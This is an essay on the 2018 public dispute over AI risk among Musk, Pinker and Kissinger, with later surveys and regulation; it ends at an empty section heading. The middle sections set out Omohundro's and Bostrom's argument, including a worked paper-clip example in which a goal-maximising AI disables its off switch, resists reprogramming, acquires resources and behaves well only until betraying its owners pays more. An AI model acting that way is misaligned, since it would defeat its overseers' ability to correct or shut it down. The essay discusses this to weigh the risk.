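# The 2018 public debate over AI risk: Musk, Kissinger and Pinker

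## The state of AI and of the argument at the start of 2018

Between February and June 2018, three famous people, none of them AI researchers, gave a wide audience their views on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Steven Pinker, a psychologist and linguist at Harvard, called the fear of annihilation by machines a delusion. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and had co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015, called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, worried instead that machines would come to make decisions in ways people could no longer explain.

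Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, a long defence of the view that reason and science have made life better, appeared on 13 February. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he had already judged the danger of AI "closer to the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". The Y2K bug was a computer failure that many people feared would happen on 1 January 2000. Later in February, Pinker said on a Wired podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk answered on Twitter on 27 February that Pinker had confused a car's software with general AI, and that if even Pinker could do that, "humanity is in deep trouble". In *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, Morris (2018) reported the quarrel for Fortune and sided with Musk.

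On 11 March Musk took questions at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. His comparison of AI with nuclear warheads made the news the same day, for instance in Lepitak (2018), *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*. Kissinger's essay for The Atlantic, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), was online by 19 May and ran in the June issue. Musk and Pinker were answering each other, but Kissinger's essay mentions neither of them.

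### What AI could do

Musk and Kissinger both drew on evidence from game-playing programs made by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In 2016 the oldest of these, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), researchers first trained AlphaGo to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results.

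*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games. It began with the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed the features specific to Go and used one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

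Self-play is a loop. At its centre is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, or parameters, written θ. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move (**p**) and a forecast of the result (*v*), on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that it has tried less often and that the network rates highly. This search yields a fresh set of move probabilities (**π**), generally better than **p** because the program has looked ahead. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z*. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

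(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared difference shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the real result. The middle part shrinks as the network's quick guess at a move gets closer to what the search found, and the last part keeps the parameters from growing too large. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search gives the network better moves to copy, all without human examples of good play.

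In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. Kissinger was struck that AlphaZero had needed only a few hours to reach a level of skill that took people 1,500 years. But the training used a lot of computing power, with Silver and colleagues running 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate training games and another 64 to train the network.

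DeepMind also trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, points out. The same training method worked for each game, but it relies on conditions that board games happen to offer: exact rules, an undisputed result, and as many practice games as the hardware can run.

Conversation offers none of these, and the AI systems the public used in those years were often brittle, meaning that they failed badly outside the conditions their designers had planned for. Kissinger's example was Tay, a chatbot designed to chat in a friendly way in the style of a 19-year-old girl, which instead made racist and sexist remarks.

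### Four terms

AlphaZero and Tesla's driving software are examples of narrow AI, which means systems built for one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had in 2018, would be a system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. For example, a single program could drive a car, keep accounts and learn a new trade.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave an early definition in his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He had in mind something like a machine that does scientific research better than all human scientists put together. He ruled out Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was clever only at chess. Musk reserved his alarm for what he called "digital superintelligence". "Narrow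 AI is not a species-level risk", he told the Austin audience, as quoted in Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*.

Musk used "species-level" to mean roughly what philosophers call an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bostrom's examples include a war fought with advanced nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule).

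### The case for danger

The argument behind the dispute came mainly from Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. In *The basic AI drives*, a paper for the first conference on AGI, Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. Bostrom developed the idea and brought it to general readers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk endorsed that August.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his conference talk, Omohundro asked the audience to imagine a robot whose goal is to play chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, regardless of how it was built.

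Omohundro argued that a powerful enough goal-seeking system will tend to make its own preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and a system that can inspect and alter itself has reason to remove such faults. With all such faults removed, it would behave as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function. He concluded that a chess-playing robot will protect its goal from alteration, because with a different goal it would play less chess. It will also gather computing power and energy, because these let it play more and better chess, and it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

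Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*, and his 2014 book relies on both. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and such skill can serve any end.

Bostrom answers the objection that a truly intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it. He argues that even if moral facts exist, and even if they move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty grasps them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Pinker had conceded this much in 2015, when he wrote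 that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something."

Orthogonality alone predicts nothing, since it only says which combinations are possible. The prediction comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a system the same intermediate aims. Bostrom's list has five:

- staying in existence
- keeping its present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving its technology
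- acquiring resources

He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for these because it suggests an urge. He remarked that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, but most have reason to.

If a system will pursue its goal this single-mindedly, it is important to give it the right one. The value alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what people want rather than a faulty statement of it. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot keeps an internal count of games won, and its designers give it the goal of making that count as large as possible. The robot can then achieve this goal without playing chess, by adding to the count directly. It is much harder to state the goal correctly when the goal is human welfare. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, said that human values are at best very difficult to pin down.

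Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted Russell in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* and added some qualifications that louder versions of the case for AI risk tend to omit. The case does not assume that human-level AI is near, that progress is exponential (Musk told his Austin audience that it was), or that machines will become malicious or conscious. Muehlhauser granted that these points do not by themselves establish a serious threat, because the technical problem might turn out easier than it looks, or governments might cooperate as they did over the ozone layer.

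Critics questioned the assumption that an AI would have a fixed, overriding goal. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), from Philosophical Disquisitions, says Bostrom's defence of orthogonality rests on the supposition that a machine *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, considers the fear of such machines misguided and summarises Omohundro's argument as the idea that, for them, the goals always justify the means. That summary is fair, and it shows where the argument is weak, because much less follows if engineers build systems with many competing aims or with goals that people can easily revise.

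### A machine told only to make paper clips

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Chen (2014) explains in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom meant it to counter the habit of picturing a superintelligence as an unusually clever maths nerd.

An example with invented numbers shows how the goal of making clips can lead a machine to disable its off switch. Suppose the machine makes a million clips a day, and its owners plan to switch it off after ten days. If they don't, it will run for a year. If it lets them switch it off, it will make 10 million clips in total. It could instead stop production for a day and try to disable the switch, with an even chance of success. It would then make 364 million clips if it succeeded and 9 million if it failed, an average of 186.5 million. A machine that ranks its options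 by the expected number of clips will therefore try to disable the switch, and would do so at any chance of success above 1 in 355.

The machine scores being switched off badly only because it would then stop making paper clips. It does not need to fear death or be hostile to its owners. Being reprogrammed to make staples scores just as badly, because the machine also judges that future by the number of clips in it. More steel and energy would allow it to make more clips, so Bostrom pictures the machine turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paper-clip factories.

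Bostrom found that the problem can persist even when a machine has a modest target, such as making just 32 paper clips. The machine could never be quite certain that it had made 32 good ones, so another check would always have some small value. So would resources for checking better, as long as the machine gave up nothing to get them and had no better use for its time. Bostrom also warned that a record of good behaviour would not prove much, because a machine that cooperated with people while this yielded the most clips would stop as soon as it expected more from getting rid of them.

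The argument that a paperclip-making machine would resist being switched off assumes that the machine has a model of the world that includes its own switch, can act on that switch, and gives no weight to what its owners want beyond paperclips. AlphaZero could only make legal moves on a board, so it had no way to act on its switch. Its victories were therefore weak evidence for the danger, whatever they implied about the speed of progress. Pinker mostly disputed the last assumption, because he expected engineers to build in safeguards as a matter of course.

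### What the public thought

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults on some of these questions between 6 and 14 June 2018, through the polling firm YouGov. They did the survey for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management.

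Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, which is close to AGI. Their chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of it by 2028, far sooner than AI researchers expected. Thirty-one percent of respondents supported building it and 27% opposed it. Thirty-four percent expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected it to be beneficial.

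Many Americans could imagine a catastrophe, but few treated it as pressing. The chapter *General attitudes toward AI* shows that when respondents rated 15 global risks over the next ten years, they placed AI among the less likely and less damaging ones. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people may have expected the harm to come later. Respondents who read a message about AI's threat to humanity gave much the same answers on military AI and on cooperation with China as those who did not. Women were less likely than men to support high-level machine intelligence (25% against 39%), which fits poorly with Pinker's suggestion that fear of AI is a male projection.

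Public opinion of AI was more negative by 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. It also found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute reported in *The AI Safety Majority* that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

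The gap between 2018 and 2026 is not a reliable measure of how far views moved, because the pollsters asked different questions and the meaning of "AI" had changed. In 2018 most respondents did not think that Google Search or Google Translate used AI. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) gives better evidence of the direction of opinion. It reports a poll in which 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025.

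## Musk's warning: is AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and does saying so help?

At SXSW a member of the audience asked Musk why his view of AI differed so much from that of the experts. Musk replied that the experts "think they know more than they do", and went on to call for regulation, which he said he does not normally favour. Going by MedCity News' *Elon Musk* and Eurasia Review, his argument ran roughly like this:

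1. AI is improving exponentially and can already do far more than almost anyone realises.
2. Narrow AI will cost jobs and produce better weapons, but only digital superintelligence threatens the whole species.
3. AI is therefore much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and nobody would let people build warheads as they please.
4. No public body oversees AI.
5. Governments should therefore create one, with "insight and then oversight", to confirm that everyone develops AI safely.

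Musk does not seem to have explained in Austin why a superintelligence would harm anyone. Preliasco (2018) offered an explanation in *Our Last Innovation?*, an article for the festival's magazine. He suggested that a machine might improve itself in ways nobody imagined and then misread a command. This is a short version of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. The call for a public body doesn't depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons, because governments already oversee aircraft and medicines, which are much less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

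Musk used the game of Go as his evidence that AI was progressing exponentially. In six to nine months, he said, AlphaGo went from losing to reasonably good players to beating the world champion, and its successor AlphaZero "literally reads the rules" of any game and then wins. This overstates what AlphaZero did, since DeepMind's programmers coded the rules of each game for it. Wins over increasingly strong opponents also show that progress was fast, but not that it was exponential. Still, AlphaGo's success surprised specialists, some of whom had expected people to stay ahead for another decade, and the pace of AI since 2018 makes Musk's general point about speed look stronger now.

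His forecast for cars was less accurate. He told the audience that by the end of 2019, self-driving cars would handle essentially all kinds of driving and be at least 100 to 200 percent safer than a person (presumably he meant two or three times as safe). He admitted that people often call his timelines optimistic. No company had such a car by the end of 2019, and Tesla's own software still needed an attentive driver. Waymo, Google's sister company, has since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but its driverless cars operate only within limited service areas.

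### Comparing software with warheads

Musk had been comparing AI to nuclear weapons for years. Isherwood, writing for the Times of Israel, dates his phrase "potentially more dangerous than nukes" to 2014. Pinker quotes it without "potentially" in *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that also appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Musk also omitted the word when he made the comparison a month after the book came out.

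Musk has a reasonable case that AI could do more harm than nuclear weapons. He told the same audience that a third world war would probably happen at some point and might bring another Dark Age, and he wanted a colony on Mars so that people could restart civilisation sooner. So he seems to have thought humanity could recover from nuclear war. If a superintelligence killed everyone or took permanent control, humanity could not recover.

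Musk's comparison is hard to judge because warheads exist and their effects are known, whereas nobody in 2018 had built a superintelligence. Comparing the two dangers requires multiplying each harm by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 30% chance of happening this century and would kill 10% of people. The average loss is then 3% of humanity. By this measure, a superintelligence that would kill everyone is the greater danger only if the chance of that happening is above 3%. Musk and his critics disagree mostly about that probability, which facts about warheads can't settle.

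Setting the probability at zero because the machine is hypothetical would be a mistake. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, recalls that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This shows that eminent sceptics can be badly wrong about a technology, though many other imagined technologies never arrived.

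Software is also much easier to copy. A warhead needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count and which take large plants to make. A trained AI system is a set of numbers in a file, and several companies now publish theirs for anyone to download. The nearest thing to uranium is computing power, since today's leading systems need whole data centres, which are hard to hide. A regulator therefore has a better chance of controlling a system before its developer finishes training it than after the file has spread.

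Even then, the methods that work for warheads may not work for AI. A warhead does nothing until someone launches it, and deterrence relies on leaders who want to survive. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes would act on its own and might resist its overseers. Limiting AI would also require states to give up far more economic value than limiting warheads does. Preliasco quotes Allison Duettmann, an AI safety researcher at the Foresight Institute, as saying that once some players are developing AI, every other player has an immediate incentive to develop AGI. Nuclear control has itself had limited success, since nine countries now have the weapons. The comparison gives some support to Musk's view of the stakes, but his remedy looks harder than he suggested.

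### Responses from other technologists

Duettmann broadly shared Musk's worry. She thought nobody could stop states and companies from developing AI, so they should coordinate to develop it safely. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, had disagreed with Musk on the festival's first day. Lepitak reports that O'Reilly thought AI would do good only if people used it with that intention.

The best-known rebuttal came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who later wrote about AI with Kissinger. "I think Elon is exactly wrong," he said on 25 May 2018 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. According to TechCrunch, Schmidt argued that Musk did not understand the benefits of a technology that would make every human being smarter. He accepted that people might misuse AI but compared it to the telephone. An inventor would still build the telephone, he said, and then look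 for ways to police its misuse. He also warned that regulation tends to favour established companies. Schmidt was not neutral, since he still sat on the board of Google's parent company, as 9to5Google's *Talking Schmidt* (2018) notes.

Musk feared a system that nobody can control. The telephone comparison doesn't address that fear, because a telephone has no plans of its own, but it is a good answer to someone who fears criminals with AI. Dafoe and Russell drew a better analogy two years earlier, comparing AI researchers who study catastrophe to nuclear engineers who study meltdowns and still recognize that cheap electricity is useful.

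### Oversight since 2018, and Musk's own record

Three laws now provide part of what Musk asked for. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for a report.

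These laws provide more of what Musk called insight than of what he called oversight. None of them requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a model, whereas the operator of a nuclear power station needs one before starting a reactor.

Musk continued to warn about AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, which Schmidt opposed, saying it would benefit China, as Prakash (2023) reported for Fortune. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, quotes Musk in its collection *AI Industry Leaders* as putting the chance of "annihilation" at 20% in February 2025. A month later Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and he said "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. The same collection includes a January 2026 forecast, apparently also his, that AI will exceed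 the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030.

Musk was also building the kind of AI he warned about. In July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter, he announced his own AI company, xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Google. Pinker had already called Musk "a bit" hypocritical in 2018 because Tesla made self-driving cars. That charge was weak, since Musk had said that narrow AI was not the danger, but it is much harder to dismiss when applied to xAI. Hypocrisy would not make the warning false, and Musk could reply that if someone is going to build a superintelligence, he would rather it were him. But this is the incentive that Duettmann described, and alarm may therefore do a harm that Pinker did not list, by leading people who are frightened of AI to join the race to build it.

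### Pinker's case that alarms do harm

Pinker thinks such warnings make the world less safe, and he argued this in *Enlightenment Now* and in an essay adapted from it for the Globe and Mail. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential threats, answered much of his argument sentence by sentence in a long critique. Its second part is *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*.

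Pinker begins with false alarms that led to disasters. Fear of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein might be developing nuclear weapons. Torres replies with alarms that were correct. For example, governments ignored warnings about Nazi Germany for too long in the 1930s. They acted on warnings about the ozone layer in the 1980s by agreeing to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

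Both sets of examples are fair, and they are a reason to look at what the person raising the alarm wants done. Musk wanted a public body to inspect AI companies. If he was wrong, inspection would cause some delay and perhaps give big companies the advantage Schmidt mentioned, but it would do far less harm than an invasion.

Pinker also argues that people have limited resources, brainpower and capacity for worry. He says climate change and nuclear war are plainly real threats, and adding exotic scenarios may make them seem less urgent. Drawing on psychology, he adds that people judge probability partly by how easily they can imagine something, so a vivid science-fiction plot can worry them as much as a genuine hazard. Torres objected to the word "exotic" and said that the study of existential risk gets very little money and has fewer publications than the study of dung beetles.

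There is some evidence against dilution, at least for the general public. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans three months after Musk's talk and found that they still ranked AI low among global risks, so the alarm doesn't seem to have drawn much of their concern away from other dangers.

Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger. If people conclude that humanity is doomed, they may see no point in giving up fossil fuels or pressing governments about nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". He also cites Gregg Easterbrook's suggestion that "collapse anxiety" makes Americans less happy than they should be, given their prosperity.

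Torres found no data behind Easterbrook's claim and argued that fear can also motivate people, giving their own career as an example. The evidence on both sides is weak. The 2013 survey links gloom to a statement about looking after one's family, but it doesn't show that warnings cause the gloom, or that gloomy people do less about the risks. Torres's career is a single example, so it doesn't show that fear generally motivates people to act.

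The Y2K bug is Pinker's main example of a technological panic. The world spent about $100 billion on reprogramming, and almost nothing happened on 1 January 2000. Torres checked Pinker's source, a short New York Times article with a video, and found it more balanced than Pinker's account. According to the video, the US Senate's final report concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent. According to the article, lessons from the Y2K work also helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

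However, Torres does not answer Pinker's best evidence, which is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems. They may have relied less on old mainframes, or used software that someone else had already fixed. Without knowing whether they did, it's hard to say how much of the $100 billion was wasted.

Finally, Pinker argues that a probability such as 0.01 for an unprecedented event only measures someone's subjective confidence, and that several biases push it upwards. Torres points to a bias in the other direction. People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, whatever the odds were, so past survival is weaker evidence of safety than they think. Torres also cites an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19 percent. This is weak evidence,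 since people who study extinction probably chose the subject because they thought it likely.

Pinker concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real". If the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, even a little harm from alarm is too much, but if it is 10%, fairly serious harm is worth accepting. So his argument against alarm based on its harms depends on his separate reasons for thinking the danger imaginary.

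### What the experts believed

Musk also said that AI experts define themselves by their intelligence and so dislike the idea that a machine could be smarter. This is a guess about their motives, and if it were right, their worry should have stayed low as machines improved. Pinker made a factual claim, that "most experts in artificial intelligence" were not losing sleep, and he says that a list of names and a survey in his book support it.

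That survey is very probably the one Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. Pinker puts "an existential catastrophe" in quotation marks, and Müller and Bostrom used nearly the same phrase for the worst outcome they listed. They asked about 550 people how likely human-level machine intelligence was to turn out well or badly for humanity, and 31% replied. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the average probability of existential catastrophe as around 7% among ordinary technical researchers and around 20% among people in more speculative fields.

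Most technical researchers thought catastrophe unlikely, which fits Pinker's claim, but someone who gives it a 7% chance has not dismissed it. Dafoe and Russell point out that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was bad on balance or worse.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had tried in 2016 to show that the experts were unworried. He wrote to 193 fellows of the main American AI society and asked when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies:

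| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of replies |
| --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as too distant to foresee and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat, though he had not asked them about threats. Russell, who was worried about AI, was among those who answered "more than 25 years". Russell and Dafoe observed that the same replies could have produced the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

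A 2018 survey is no better as a test. Kelleher (2018), in *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, reported that more than a third of the 979 people Pew Research questioned feared AI would leave people worse off by 2030. Pew's "experts" included business and policy leaders, and being worse off is much milder than extinction.

The largest survey since then, published in January 2024, collected answers from more than 2,700 AI researchers. Half of them put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the researchers disagreed widely about the nature of the risks.

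Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same AI society, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Only about one in seven of the researchers approached gave answers, so if other sceptics also stayed away, the results exaggerate the concern. But researchers who publicly share the concern are no longer rare. In May 2023 many leading researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety lists among the signatories Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

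The surveys suggest that the typical AI researcher now thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but far from impossible. Individual estimates range from Yann LeCun's of about zero to Roman Yampolskiy's of 99%, so either Musk or Pinker could easily list distinguished supporters.

### How Russell ended up on a list of sceptics

In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, an article for Salon, Torres (2019) pointed out that Pinker had wrongly named Stuart Russell among the "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Russell had published *Yes, We Are Worried* more than a year before Pinker's book appeared. When Torres wrote to him, Russell replied that he had seen the passage and "I agree it's an incorrect characterization."

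Pinker defended himself a few days later in an email that a colleague published with his permission. He argued that Russell says there are reasons for optimism in the article the book cites, and lists five ways in which people will manage the risks. Pinker took these as reasons to think the fears were misconceived to begin with. He accused Russell of a "two-step" of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, then announcing that it must have them.

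This criticism of Russell's argument may or may not be a good one, but it doesn't make Russell a sceptic. He thought the risk was real and that people could manage it if they worked on it. Years later he was among the researchers interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a set of conversations about why they remained concerned.

Torres also points out a factual error that matters. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, but Torres cites a count of at least 45 such projects, one of them at Harvard. The disputes over quotation matter less. Pinker quoted a sentence about the "seduction" of apocalyptic thinking from Eric Zencey, whom he called an engineer. Zencey, a political economist who fears ecological collapse, told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context". Pinker answered that he had used it as an apt saying and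 had not claimed Zencey as an ally, and that Zencey had himself warned of the narcissistic appeal of such thinking. That seems a fair defence, since Pinker's argument doesn't depend on what Zencey believes.

Other readers disagreed about how much all this should count against the book. Haggstrom (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, said that he no longer considered Pinker an honest and trustworthy scholar. He recalled that when they debated in Brussels in October 2017, Pinker repeated old mistakes and added new ones, including one that Haggstrom had tried to prevent minutes earlier. A commenter in the online discussion *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* called the chapter an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book. The commenter also found Torres's critique too sprawling to persuade Pinker, and suggested starting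 with the fact that Pinker had drastically misrepresented Russell.

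## Pinker's four arguments against the danger, and the replies

Pinker's complaint about alarm is persuasive only if the danger is remote, and in *Enlightenment Now* he gave four reasons for thinking it is. He denied that general intelligence is a coherent idea, that a machine could improve itself quickly, that a smart machine would want power, and that it would disastrously misread its orders. He has changed his position little since then. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, Pinker stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paper-clip machine.

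The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Scott Aaronson gave Pinker the most useful replies. Russell debated him on a podcast in June 2020. Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a long review saying he loved most of the book.

### Intelligence as a set of gadgets

In the passage that Popular Science printed from the book, Pinker argues roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain.
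2. People and machines gain such knowledge by testing explanations against the world, one domain at a time, and a faster computer does not supply it.
3. So there is no single stuff that animals have a little of, people have more of, and machines could have without limit.
4. AGI is therefore "barely coherent", and as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build one.

Pinker had good examples in 2018. One program described a photograph of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a slight change to the scoring rules could make a game-playing program fail.

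This view also explains his quarrel with Musk. On the Wired podcast Pinker called self-driving cars "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see", and pointed out that Musk did not expect his own cars to mow people down on the pavement. Musk replied, in a tweet that Morris reproduces, that general AI "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". Presumably he meant that a car's utility function covers only how a trip goes, while a general system could have goals about anything. Musk assumed that Pinker had missed the distinction between narrow and general AI. It seems more likely that Pinker knew the distinction and rejected it, because he expected only narrow systems that kept improving. But then his jibe about cars assumes the point in dispute, because if general systems are possible, a car's good behaviour is almost no evidence of how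 they would act.

Pinker was wrong about the projects. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had published the count of 45 that Torres later cited, and it included DeepMind and OpenAI. Baum later argued in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) that false claims about superintelligence are hard to correct once they spread, so preventing them is more valuable than correcting them. By 2026 AGI was the declared aim of some of the world's richest companies. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called on the leading laboratories to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel notes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that Musk quickly co-signed.

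Whether AGI is a coherent concept is a harder question. Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, accepts that minds contain many special-purpose modules, but thinks they plainly have some general problem-solving ability too. Isaac Newton had more of it than an invented dunce, who has more than a chicken. Aaronson adds that Newton's brain was probably nowhere near any physical limit, because it had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food his ancestors could find. Russell made a similar point about chimpanzees, which can beat people at remembering strings of digits. He said that nobody can rank the two species on a single scale, but that this has not protected chimpanzees from people.

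Pinker and Aaronson returned to the question in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker now defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so there were as many intelligences as goals and environments. Aaronson replied with an example instead of a definition: a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, he argued, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and mentioned Einstein's impractical plan for a world government.

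In a second round that July, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone would recognise Superman, but it doesn't follow that engineers can produce him by scaling up steroids. Aaronson pointed out that this was a different claim, because if people would recognise a thing on sight, the idea of it is coherent and the only question left is whether anyone can build it. That seems right, and it changes Pinker's philosophical objection into a prediction about what engineers can build.

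The forecast has done badly so far. Pinker wrote in June 2022 that no one was using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. People now routinely use its successors for both. A single model can also write software, translate and produce original mathematical proofs, though nobody built a separate gadget for each task. Pinker admitted in the same essay that his intuitions about what such networks could do had already turned out to be wrong.

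Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He could be right, although people said much the same about abilities that the models now have. Someone can also accept AGI without believing that building it would kill everyone. Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before it had that name, considers that thesis "extremely incorrect".

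### Chip factories and the speed of self-improvement

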